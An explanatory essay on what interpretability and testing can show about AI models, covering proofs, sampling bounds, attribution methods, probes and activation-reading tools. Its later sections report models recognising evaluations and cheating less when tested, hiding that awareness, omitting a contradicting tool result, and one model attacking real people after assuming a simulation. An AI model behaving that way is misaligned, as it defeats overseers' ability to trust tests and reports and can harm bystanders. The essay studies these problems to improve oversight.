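Even if researchers could find circuits easily, the circuits might not help them predict much. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues this from computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. By contrast, astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without simulating every moment in between.

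The essay's author takes the idea of irreducibility from Beckage and colleagues, who think that many ecosystems are irreducible because their parts interact in so many ways. The author expects the same of an advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings. If so, the most efficient way to predict what the system will do in an environment would be to run it in exactly that environment, and studying its internals would provide no shortcut.

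The author cites the Human Brain Project as a warning, because this $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain made little progress towards an accurate causal model. But AI researchers already have what that project was trying to build, since they can run an exact copy of their network as often as they like. The author's reply to a similar objection is that easier access would speed up the work only moderately, because it doesn't remove the irreducibility.

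Nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible, and the argument that they are rests on an analogy with biology. In the comments on the essay, a reader named Erik raised a stronger objection. People can't predict which moves the chess program AlphaZero will make without running it, but if they roughly know how it works, they can predict that it will win. Many questions about safety are similarly coarse. The essay already allows for some predictions like this, such as predicting the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. But its author expects them to be limited in scope and remained somewhat pessimistic in reply to Erik.

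The argument also concerns single runs, while people often want to know something about all possible runs. Even if there is no quick way to multiply two particular numbers, we can prove that the product of any two even numbers is even without multiplying anything.

### Proofs shorter than trying everything

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove facts about all of a network's runs at once. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists. Establishing this accuracy by testing every list takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

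The team found that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, so the largest number dominates, and the head then copies whatever it attends to. Attention takes a weighted average, so the team could prove that a network must be right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists, which have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number. Checking only the simpler lists took about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than checking every list, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

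Shorter proofs relied more heavily on the explanation. For example, they grouped all the much smaller numbers in a list and assumed the worst case for the group. The best of these proofs took about $2^{21}$ operations but guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy. The networks were as accurate as before, but the guarantee was weaker because the explanation was incomplete, and a proof has to assume that anything missing from the explanation reduces accuracy as much as possible. With other approximations, the guarantee fell almost to zero.

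This gives researchers a way to measure how much they understand. If an explanation captures what a network does, it should allow a shorter proof, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this test to two earlier teams' differing explanations of the same kind of small network. The networks combined elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation alone. Their own explanation, which unified the two, gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. However, a proof of accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one.

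The networks that pick the largest number have no MLP, the component that holds most of a transformer's neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed the MLP in a single-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that its 512 neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the MLP's error in a number of steps proportional to its number of parameters, without running all 3,481 inputs. But they used an undemanding standard, counting a bound as meaningful if the error was smaller than the quantity the neurons were computing.

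Deeper networks are harder because errors can accumulate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out how a proof might work for a language model, using a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but describes several layers with one set of features. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible gap between the description and the real activations at layer $\ell$, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell \leq K_\ell\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \tau_\ell,$$

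where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\tau_\ell$ is the new error from describing that layer. If every $K_\ell$ is 2, an error at the start can be about a thousand times larger after ten layers.

In practice, small errors often partly cancel, but a proof can't assume this without a reason. Even in their one-layer networks, when Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why such noise doesn't build up. If they are right, a researcher could understand everything important about a network and still be unable to prove much about it. They suggest aiming instead for estimates that hold in typical cases, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

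The crosscoder method at least doesn't require someone to write a new proof by hand for each network and task, work that AI-written proofs may also reduce. The team tested it on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Part of the error came from several features acting on the same neuron. When the team trained the crosscoder to avoid this, it kept about 60% of an MLP's performance with only one feature per neuron on each input, compared with 10% before. They obtained meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but none for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also work one layer at a time when they certify how far an SAE can depart from a language model, because verifiers cannot yet handle the full model.

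## Does an explanation hold on inputs where it was not checked?

Nobody can yet prove a claim about every input to a large language model, so researchers usually check an explanation on a sample of inputs. Suppose a researcher claims that a model refuses a request whenever its activations extend far enough in a certain direction, and she finds no exception in 3,000 prompts. How confident she can be that the claim holds for other prompts depends on how she chose the 3,000 and where the others come from.

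### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose the claim fails on a share $p$ of prompts, and the researcher picks each prompt at random, independently of the rest. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. For 3,000 clean tests it is 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be zero, but these tests can't show that. The researcher would need three billion clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses.

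The tests also have to be independent. If she made her 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 questions a hundred times each, and the claim fails for some questions however they are worded, she has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. Prompts that she used to come up with the claim don't count, because she chose the claim to fit them.

The bound applies to prompts from the same source as the tests. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that testing produces input $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that real use does. Suppose that use makes any input at most $w$ times as likely as testing did, so $Q(x) \leq w\,P(x)$. If $F$ is the set of inputs on which the claim fails, then, with the same 95% confidence,

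$$Q(F) = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x) \;\leq\; w \sum_{x \in F} P(x) \;=\; w\,P(F) \;\leq\; \frac{3w}{n}.$$

For example, medical questions might make up 1% of the test prompts and 20% of the prompts in use, with the prompts otherwise alike. Then $w$ is 20 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2%. In the worst case, every failure is on a medical question. Only about 30 of the 3,000 tests were medical, so up to 10% of medical questions could fail, which is 2% of all prompts in use.

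If testing could never have produced a medical question, no value of $w$ is large enough, so there is no bound and the claim might fail on every medical question. If medical questions are rare in use, these failures would add little to the overall failure rate, but someone who wanted to know about medical questions still couldn't tell whether the claim holds on them.

It is also hard to know $w$ in advance, since users find new purposes for a model after its release. People trying to get around its refusals add to the problem by looking for inputs on which the claim fails. So researchers need another reason to think that the network will treat untested inputs like tested ones. An explanation of how the network works might provide one, but only if the explanation also holds on the untested inputs.

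### Equal scores and opposite behaviour

Some popular explanations can fail on inputs very close to the one they explain. Feature attribution methods score each part of an input, such as a loan applicant's income, by how much it contributed to the output. (Here, "feature" means a part of the input, not a direction in activation space.) People often use the scores to predict how a slightly different input would have changed the output, such as whether a higher income would have made approval more likely.

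Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a family of these methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used, can do no better than guessing at such predictions. Methods in this family are complete, meaning that the scores for an input add up to the model's output minus its average output on some comparison inputs, called the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

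With one feature and a baseline of zero, completeness alone fixes the score, which must be $f(x) - f(0)$. Now compare two functions at $x = 1$:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x).$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $g(x)$ | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Both functions get a score of 1. But if $x$ is income and the output is the chance of approval, a small rise in income helps the applicant under $f$ and hurts them under $g$. Functions can also respond identically to a small change and get different scores. The function $\min(x,\; 9x - 4)$ equals $f$ everywhere above 0.5, but it is $-4$ at zero, so its score is 5.

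The score goes wrong because it depends on the baseline, which may be far from the input in question. A flexible model can do almost anything near $x$ and then make up the difference on the way to the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Suppose someone has to tell from the score alone whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let $a$ be their lowest chance of being right across all rising models and $b$ their lowest chance across all falling ones. Then

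$$a + b \leq 1,$$

and tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1. The theorem requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood of $x$ and that the possible models include enough functions made of straight pieces. Networks of ReLU neurons meet the second condition.

The theorem leaves open whether the scores work for models that people actually train, because $a$ and $b$ are worst cases over all possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether the scores could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if small changes to the feature mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Two simpler kinds of method sometimes did much better on the tabular data. One uses the slope of the output at $x$, and the other, called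 LIME, fits a linear model to the network's outputs near $x$. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The paper's remedy is to run the model on the changed inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models in which a 5% change to any of ten pixels can shift the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This works only if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, since otherwise it could change unexpectedly between two tested points. Like $w$ in the sampling bound, that limit has to come from somewhere other than the tests. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features.

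### A defence of approximate explanations

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts much of this criticism but still defends these methods. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model, while the alternative is to build a model simple enough to read. Oh concedes that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, that many popular methods give unstable results, and that researchers rarely have a true explanation to compare them with.

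The defence depends on what the explanation is for. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding what it models. A biologist who trains a network to predict disease from blood samples may not care how the network works. If an attribution method gives one protein a high score, she can test in the laboratory whether that protein affects the disease. If it does, she has learned something, even if the score misdescribed the network. Oh compares this to the simplified models scientists routinely use, which help people understand the world despite being partly false.

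This is a reasonable defence of using explanations to generate hypotheses, but it depends mostly on the laboratory test. Oh also assumes that the network predicts the phenomenon well, and excludes generative models, such as chatbots. For many people who study language models, the network itself is the phenomenon. They can still follow the biologist's example by treating an explanation as a guess and testing it on the network, but they are then relying on a finite number of tests again, with the same bound of $3w/n$.

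### Features that change when the wording changes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also approximations, and researchers usually check them on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff examined how slight changes to the text affect SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder uses a few active features to reproduce what an MLP does to its input. A safety auditor who relies on features from either needs to know whether the same features stay active when someone rephrases a request.

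The team took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and chose an ambiguous word in each. They changed the words before it in three ways. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced every content word, and the last had a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the activations at the ambiguous word for all the versions and noted the lowest and highest value of each activation. They treated every combination of values within these ranges, which together form a box in activation space, as a possible input. They then searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence.

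The table gives the overlap between the two lists, averaged over the layers of each model. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 features that share 14 have an overlap of $14/26 \approx 0.54$.

| Model and stand-in | One synonym | All content words | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
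| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The points that produced these numbers are not real paraphrases. A box around a few sentences' activations also contains a huge number of combinations that no sentence may ever produce. In the paper's main example, someone asks how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and the mildest change replaces "someone" with "somebody". At the worst point in the box, four features related to biology disappear from the eight strongest, but this doesn't show that they disappear when a person types "somebody". The overlap could be considerably higher for real paraphrases. It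 could also be even lower for the boxes, since a search may miss the worst point.

A change in the features doesn't necessarily mean the stand-in is wrong. Ladner and Althoff report that the underlying model's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. If the network itself is doing something different, a faithful stand-in should show different features, so a stand-in whose features never changed would be useless even though it looked stable.

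They therefore also measured the gap between the stand-in and the network directly. For an SAE, this gap is the largest error in any single activation it rebuilds, anywhere in the box. Searching for points with large errors gives a lower limit on the gap, and a verifier can prove an upper limit. For the Llama SAE at layer 1, the median gap was between 0.055 and 0.225 with one synonym, and between 0.187 and 1.935 with rewritten sentences. For the GPT-2 SAE at layer 1, the gap was below 1, but the network's own activations changed by similar amounts on these inputs. Gaps grew in later layers. Both the lower and upper limits increased, so loose upper limits can't explain the trend.

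Training can reduce the gap. Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 with an extra penalty based on how large its error could be anywhere in the box. This lowered the proven upper limit on the error by about 90%, and the number of features active on an ordinary sentence fell from 74 to 14. The median upper limit was still about 50, although the activations in a typical box were within about 0.7 of its centre. The proof may overestimate the largest possible error.

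The retrained SAE also did worse close to the original sentences. When each activation could move by only 0.01, retraining raised the median upper limit from 11.0 to 30.4. When each could move by 0.1, retraining lowered it from 320.4 to 94.6. A stand-in that is better over a wide region can therefore be worse near the examples researchers normally use to judge it.

Even after retraining, the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. It calculates the highest and lowest value each feature can take, and a feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. A feature that fails this test may still stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff think the low number mostly reflects the instability of GPT-2 itself, which is plausible given the 21% figure.

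### Probes that learn something else

A probe can be right on every test and still detect the wrong property. Suppose a model records whether a request is harmful ($+1$) or harmless ($-1$) along one direction in its activations, and whether the wording is blunt ($+3$) or polite ($-3$) along a second. Both directions have the same small amount of random noise. A researcher trains a probe on examples in which every harmful request happens to be blunt and every harmless one polite.

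The best linear probe for these examples weights the two directions in proportion to how well they separate the groups, which is 1 to 3. Its score is

$$s = 1 \times (\text{harm}) + 3 \times (\text{bluntness}),$$

and it labels a request harmful if $s$ is positive.

| Request | Harm | Bluntness | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blunt | +1 | +3 | +10 | harmful |
| Harmless, polite | −1 | −3 | −10 | harmless |
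| Harmful, polite | +1 | −3 | −8 | harmless |
| Harmless, blunt | −1 | +3 | +8 | harmful |

If the researcher sets aside 3,000 examples from the same collection, the probe will get almost all of them right, but it will fail on nearly every polite harmful request. These requests had no chance of appearing in the tests, so the failures don't contradict the sampling bound. The activations contained the information about harm, but the probe could fit the training data without using it.

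One possible remedy is to include training examples that break the pattern. If one in ten does, and there is little noise, the best linear probe relies mostly on the first direction. But the researcher has to think of politeness before she can collect polite harmful requests, and real data may contain many such patterns. More flexible methods have the same problem. A transformation that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on another.

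Unlike ordinary prompts, prompts written for a test often also look like a test. If the network can detect this, every behaviour and internal state that a researcher records may occur only when it is being tested.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists clues such as made-up data, inconsistent responses from the model's tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. More capable models detect more of these clues, so a newer generation may detect that a test is artificial when an older one did not.

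The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published new evidence in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

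Suppose a model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of test runs and misbehaves only when that possibility has not occurred to it. If 3,000 test runs are clean, only about 120 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it isn't thinking about tests. The sampling bound for those runs is $3/120 = 2.5\%$. If the model never thinks about tests in real use, its failure rate there could be 25 times the 0.1% bound calculated from all 3,000 runs. If it recognised every test, the runs would give no bound on that rate.

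That is a worst case, because a model might consider whether a situation is a test, or even conclude that it is, and still behave as it otherwise would. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, Claude may mention that it suspects a test but should behave consistently anyway. It therefore matters how much awareness of a test changes what a model does.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) quotes findings from the report that Anthropic published with its model Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A rating of 6 or more meant that signs of awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus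 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% is lower than AISI's 96% partly because Anthropic used a stricter standard, counting transcripts in which awareness seemed to influence a choice, while AISI counted runs in which the model considered the question. The two also used different tests. As cheema points out, the 43% doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. It also depends on interpretability tools and a judge being accurate on these particular transcripts, and their readings have to generalise like any other explanation.

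A researcher can measure the effect by changing only the clue and comparing the results. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. The task offered a tempting way to cheat, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

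This finding comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests how a test could mislead. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most tasks and averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task from another benchmark that had exploitable flaws. Its low average may partly reflect its ability to recognise tasks designed to tempt it into cheating.

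OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how often six models complied with warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six complied less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of runs from real use.

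The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of the runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the test material, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The pairing of test cases with real ones was only approximate, and six models are a small sample. Still, the result means that testers can't correct for awareness by assuming that models always behave better when they know they are being tested. The test remained useful for ranking models, since those that scored higher also tended to do better in real use.

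Testers can't reliably set aside the runs in which a model recognises the test and trust the rest, because models don't always write down what they notice. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For the model before it, the figures were 72% and 11%.

AISI's newer findings give more reason to doubt that a model missed something just because its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this can also notice an odd file name without writing about it. Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their written reasoning when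 told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave topics out without being told to.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as tests. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation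 as simulated.

Starting from real conversations can make tests more like real use. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has new models continue them, while another model simulates any tool responses. This brings $w$ in the sampling bound closer to 1 for the kinds of request that people already make. But inconsistencies in the simulated responses can let the model tell that it is being tested, and past conversations don't include tasks that nobody has asked for yet. OpenAI also monitors models used inside the company, where nothing needs to be simulated, but rare failures may take a long time to appear there and the monitors can miss them.

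Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests measuring how well a model can evade detection and using the result to decide how far to trust other tests. The relevant abilities include noticing tests, working out what a monitor looks for and controlling what appears in written reasoning. If a model does badly at all of these, its clean record on other tests is roughly as strong as evidence as the sampling bound implies. This method works only if the model shows its full ability during the measurement, and a model that recognises tests could also recognise this one and hide its ability.

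## Can interpretability show what a model believes or intends?

Saying that a model is hiding its ability is a claim about what it intends, and even in a simple case that claim goes well beyond the recorded facts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

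Researchers might find a direction in the activations that predicts whether the tool returned 492. Saying that the model believes the tool returned 492 also implies that the direction stands for this fact and not for something that accompanies it, and that the model takes the fact to be true instead of merely considering it. Saying that the model meant to deceive further implies that it chose its answer because that answer would leave a false impression. Even establishing what the direction stands for requires a theory, and Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers are still trying to explain what makes a representation stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things.

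### Three accounts of belief

On a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has whatever beliefs and aims we need to attribute to it to predict its behaviour well. A chess program wants to protect its queen if we can best predict its moves by assuming that it does. Internal evidence then matters only if it improves the predictions. If Opus 4.6 wants to mislead people about the tool, it should leave out the 492 more often when users can't see the tool's output than when they can, a prediction we can test without looking inside the network.

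Other philosophers think that a belief is an internal state with a certain causal role. Evidence for P produces the belief that P, which combines with aims and other beliefs to guide action. Two systems could then behave alike and believe different things, much as two networks can compute XOR in different ways. Interpretability is most useful under this account, because testing for a belief requires intervening on internal states. Changing the state that stands for 492 should change everything that depends on it, including the model's answer when someone asks what the tool returned. To show that a model intended to deceive, researchers would need to find that a representation of the user's false impression helped to select the answer.

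A third position is that words like "belief" and "intention" don't apply to language models. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no beliefs in the full sense, because it cannot check what it writes against the world. This argument applies less clearly to agents that run code and change course when a test fails. Another argument is that a model can write a lying villain's dialogue, and represent the lie in detail, without anyone lying. No direction in the activations would persuade someone who holds this position that a model has beliefs, but they could still study which inputs and activations cause a model to leave out a tool's result.

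Recording more activations can't settle which account is right, because the accounts differ on what the recordings would have to show. This matters mainly when a model's statements, actions and internal states are inconsistent with one another.

### Lies that nobody staged

To train a probe to detect lying, researchers need examples they know are lies. They usually get them by telling a model to lie or by putting it in a scenario that calls for lying. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on a Llama model they had instructed to be honest or dishonest. The probes then flagged most of the deceptive answers in rather different scenarios, such as one in which the model conceals insider trading. This makes it less likely that the probes had only learned to recognise the instruction, but researchers had staged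 the new scenarios too.

The researcher whose probe failed on polite harmful requests could collect such requests and label them. Spontaneous lies are harder to label. A model that gives a false answer may be lying, mistaken or playing a part, and labeling the answer a lie depends on knowing what the model believes, which is what the probe is meant to detect.

Researchers can narrow down why a model gave a false answer by using questions it otherwise answers correctly. If it names Paris as the capital of France in a hundred ordinary conversations and Lyon in one where a wrong answer benefits it, the error probably isn't due to ignorance. But the model may have taken the conversation for a game rather than tried to deceive. Researchers can also train a model to have a known hidden aim and test whether their tools find it, but a deliberately trained aim may look different inside the network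 from one that arose by accident.

### What is true and what a person would say

The Alignment Research Center described a harder version of this problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that a model has but may not reveal. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people monitor by camera. The system predicts events in the vault well enough to operate the defences. Its owners want to train a "reporter" that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

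| What happened | Camera shows | What the system has worked out | What a person would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | diamond | there | there |
| A thief took the diamond | empty stand | gone | gone |
| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | diamond | gone | there |

One possible reporter translates what the system has inferred, and another predicts what a person watching the camera would say. Both give the right answer in the first two cases, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them. Adding the third case makes the problem worse if the photograph fools the people who label that case, because training then rewards the reporter that predicts what a person would say.

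The report described many remedies and how each could still produce the wrong reporter. Penalising complicated reporters, for example, could fail because predicting people might be simpler than translating the system's own concepts into human ones. These counterexamples apply to particular proposals and don't prove that no proposal can work.

Language models learn from human writing, so a direction in a model's activations that seems to separate true statements from false ones may instead separate what people would say from what they wouldn't. Researchers can test for this with common misconceptions. Many people would say that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, so a probe for truth and a probe for popular opinion should give different results for that claim. This test works only where the researcher knows better than most people. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that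 a theorem is true even when no person could, but this doesn't show that the model believes the theorem.

### Turning activations into paragraphs

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) get around the need for human labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error,

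$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

The NLAs in the study explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. An NLA is rewarded for rebuilding the activation vector, not for matching what a person would answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that its reports may be honest even when the model's own would not be.

However, the reward doesn't require the paragraphs to mean what they seem to mean, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the team reworded the paragraphs, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

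In the rigged-tool case, the NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that answer. A separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this. The NLA's text mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the team thinks the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. This is reasonable, but the NLA reads only one layer, so a plan could have been present elsewhere.

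Interventions provide stronger evidence that an NLA's text describes something the model uses. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at a single token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. On the causal account of belief, this is the right kind of evidence, because the edit changed what the model seemed to take to be true and its choice changed accordingly. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

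The team also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that models don't write down. They accept that they can't check the results directly because "the model's true belief is unobservable", so they made changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion and checked that the NLA's reports changed to match. Signs of awareness appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic did not raise the rate in any of the 11 evaluations where the team tried it.

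These results fit the hypothesis that the model suspects a test, but they also fit the weaker hypothesis that it detects text resembling an exam. Rewriting an exam question as a casual request makes it look less like an exam, so a state that represents "this text resembles an exam" would respond in the same way as one that represents "someone is testing me". The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic was enough to trigger it.

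An NLA's text can also be fluent and false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a famous source that the passage did not include. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often right than isolated ones. Researchers can find such errors by reading the passage, but they have no comparable text to check when the claim is about what the model suspects or wants.

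The verbalizer may also add its own mental language. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on summaries by another Claude model that was told to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" as it reads a text. They acknowledge that this "leads the witness" and may introduce unknown biases. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts". The experiments support the more modest claim that activations carry information that a second model can often put into words.

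### Turning activations into single words

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words instead of paragraphs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to the vector at one layer and position would change the model's final vectors, there and at later positions. They average this over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

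They then multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. The team also split the model's wider representation of each concept into a part the lens can express and a remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder worked in 5%, although the remainder held about 93% of the variance.

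The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so it isn't surprising that changing those directions changes the words. Tests of reasoning are more informative. When the team replaced "ant" with "spider" inside the model during a question about legs, the answer changed from 6 to 8. The model had used the concept to work out the number of legs, which is part of what the causal account requires of a belief.

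Another swap shows that a model's internal states may not divide up the way human beliefs do. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe how researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state while it was reading a Spanish passage. When asked about the passage, the model identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish. One state guided its answers and another guided its writing, so the question of whether it believed the passage was in Spanish may have no single answer.

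The lens can also mislead people about what a model takes to be true. A model may be disposed to say a word because it accepts an idea, rejects it or has just read about it. Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept appeared more often when a model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned, and that merely mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. If "fake" appears while a model reads search results, the word may refer to the results, the whole situation or a possibility that the model has dismissed.

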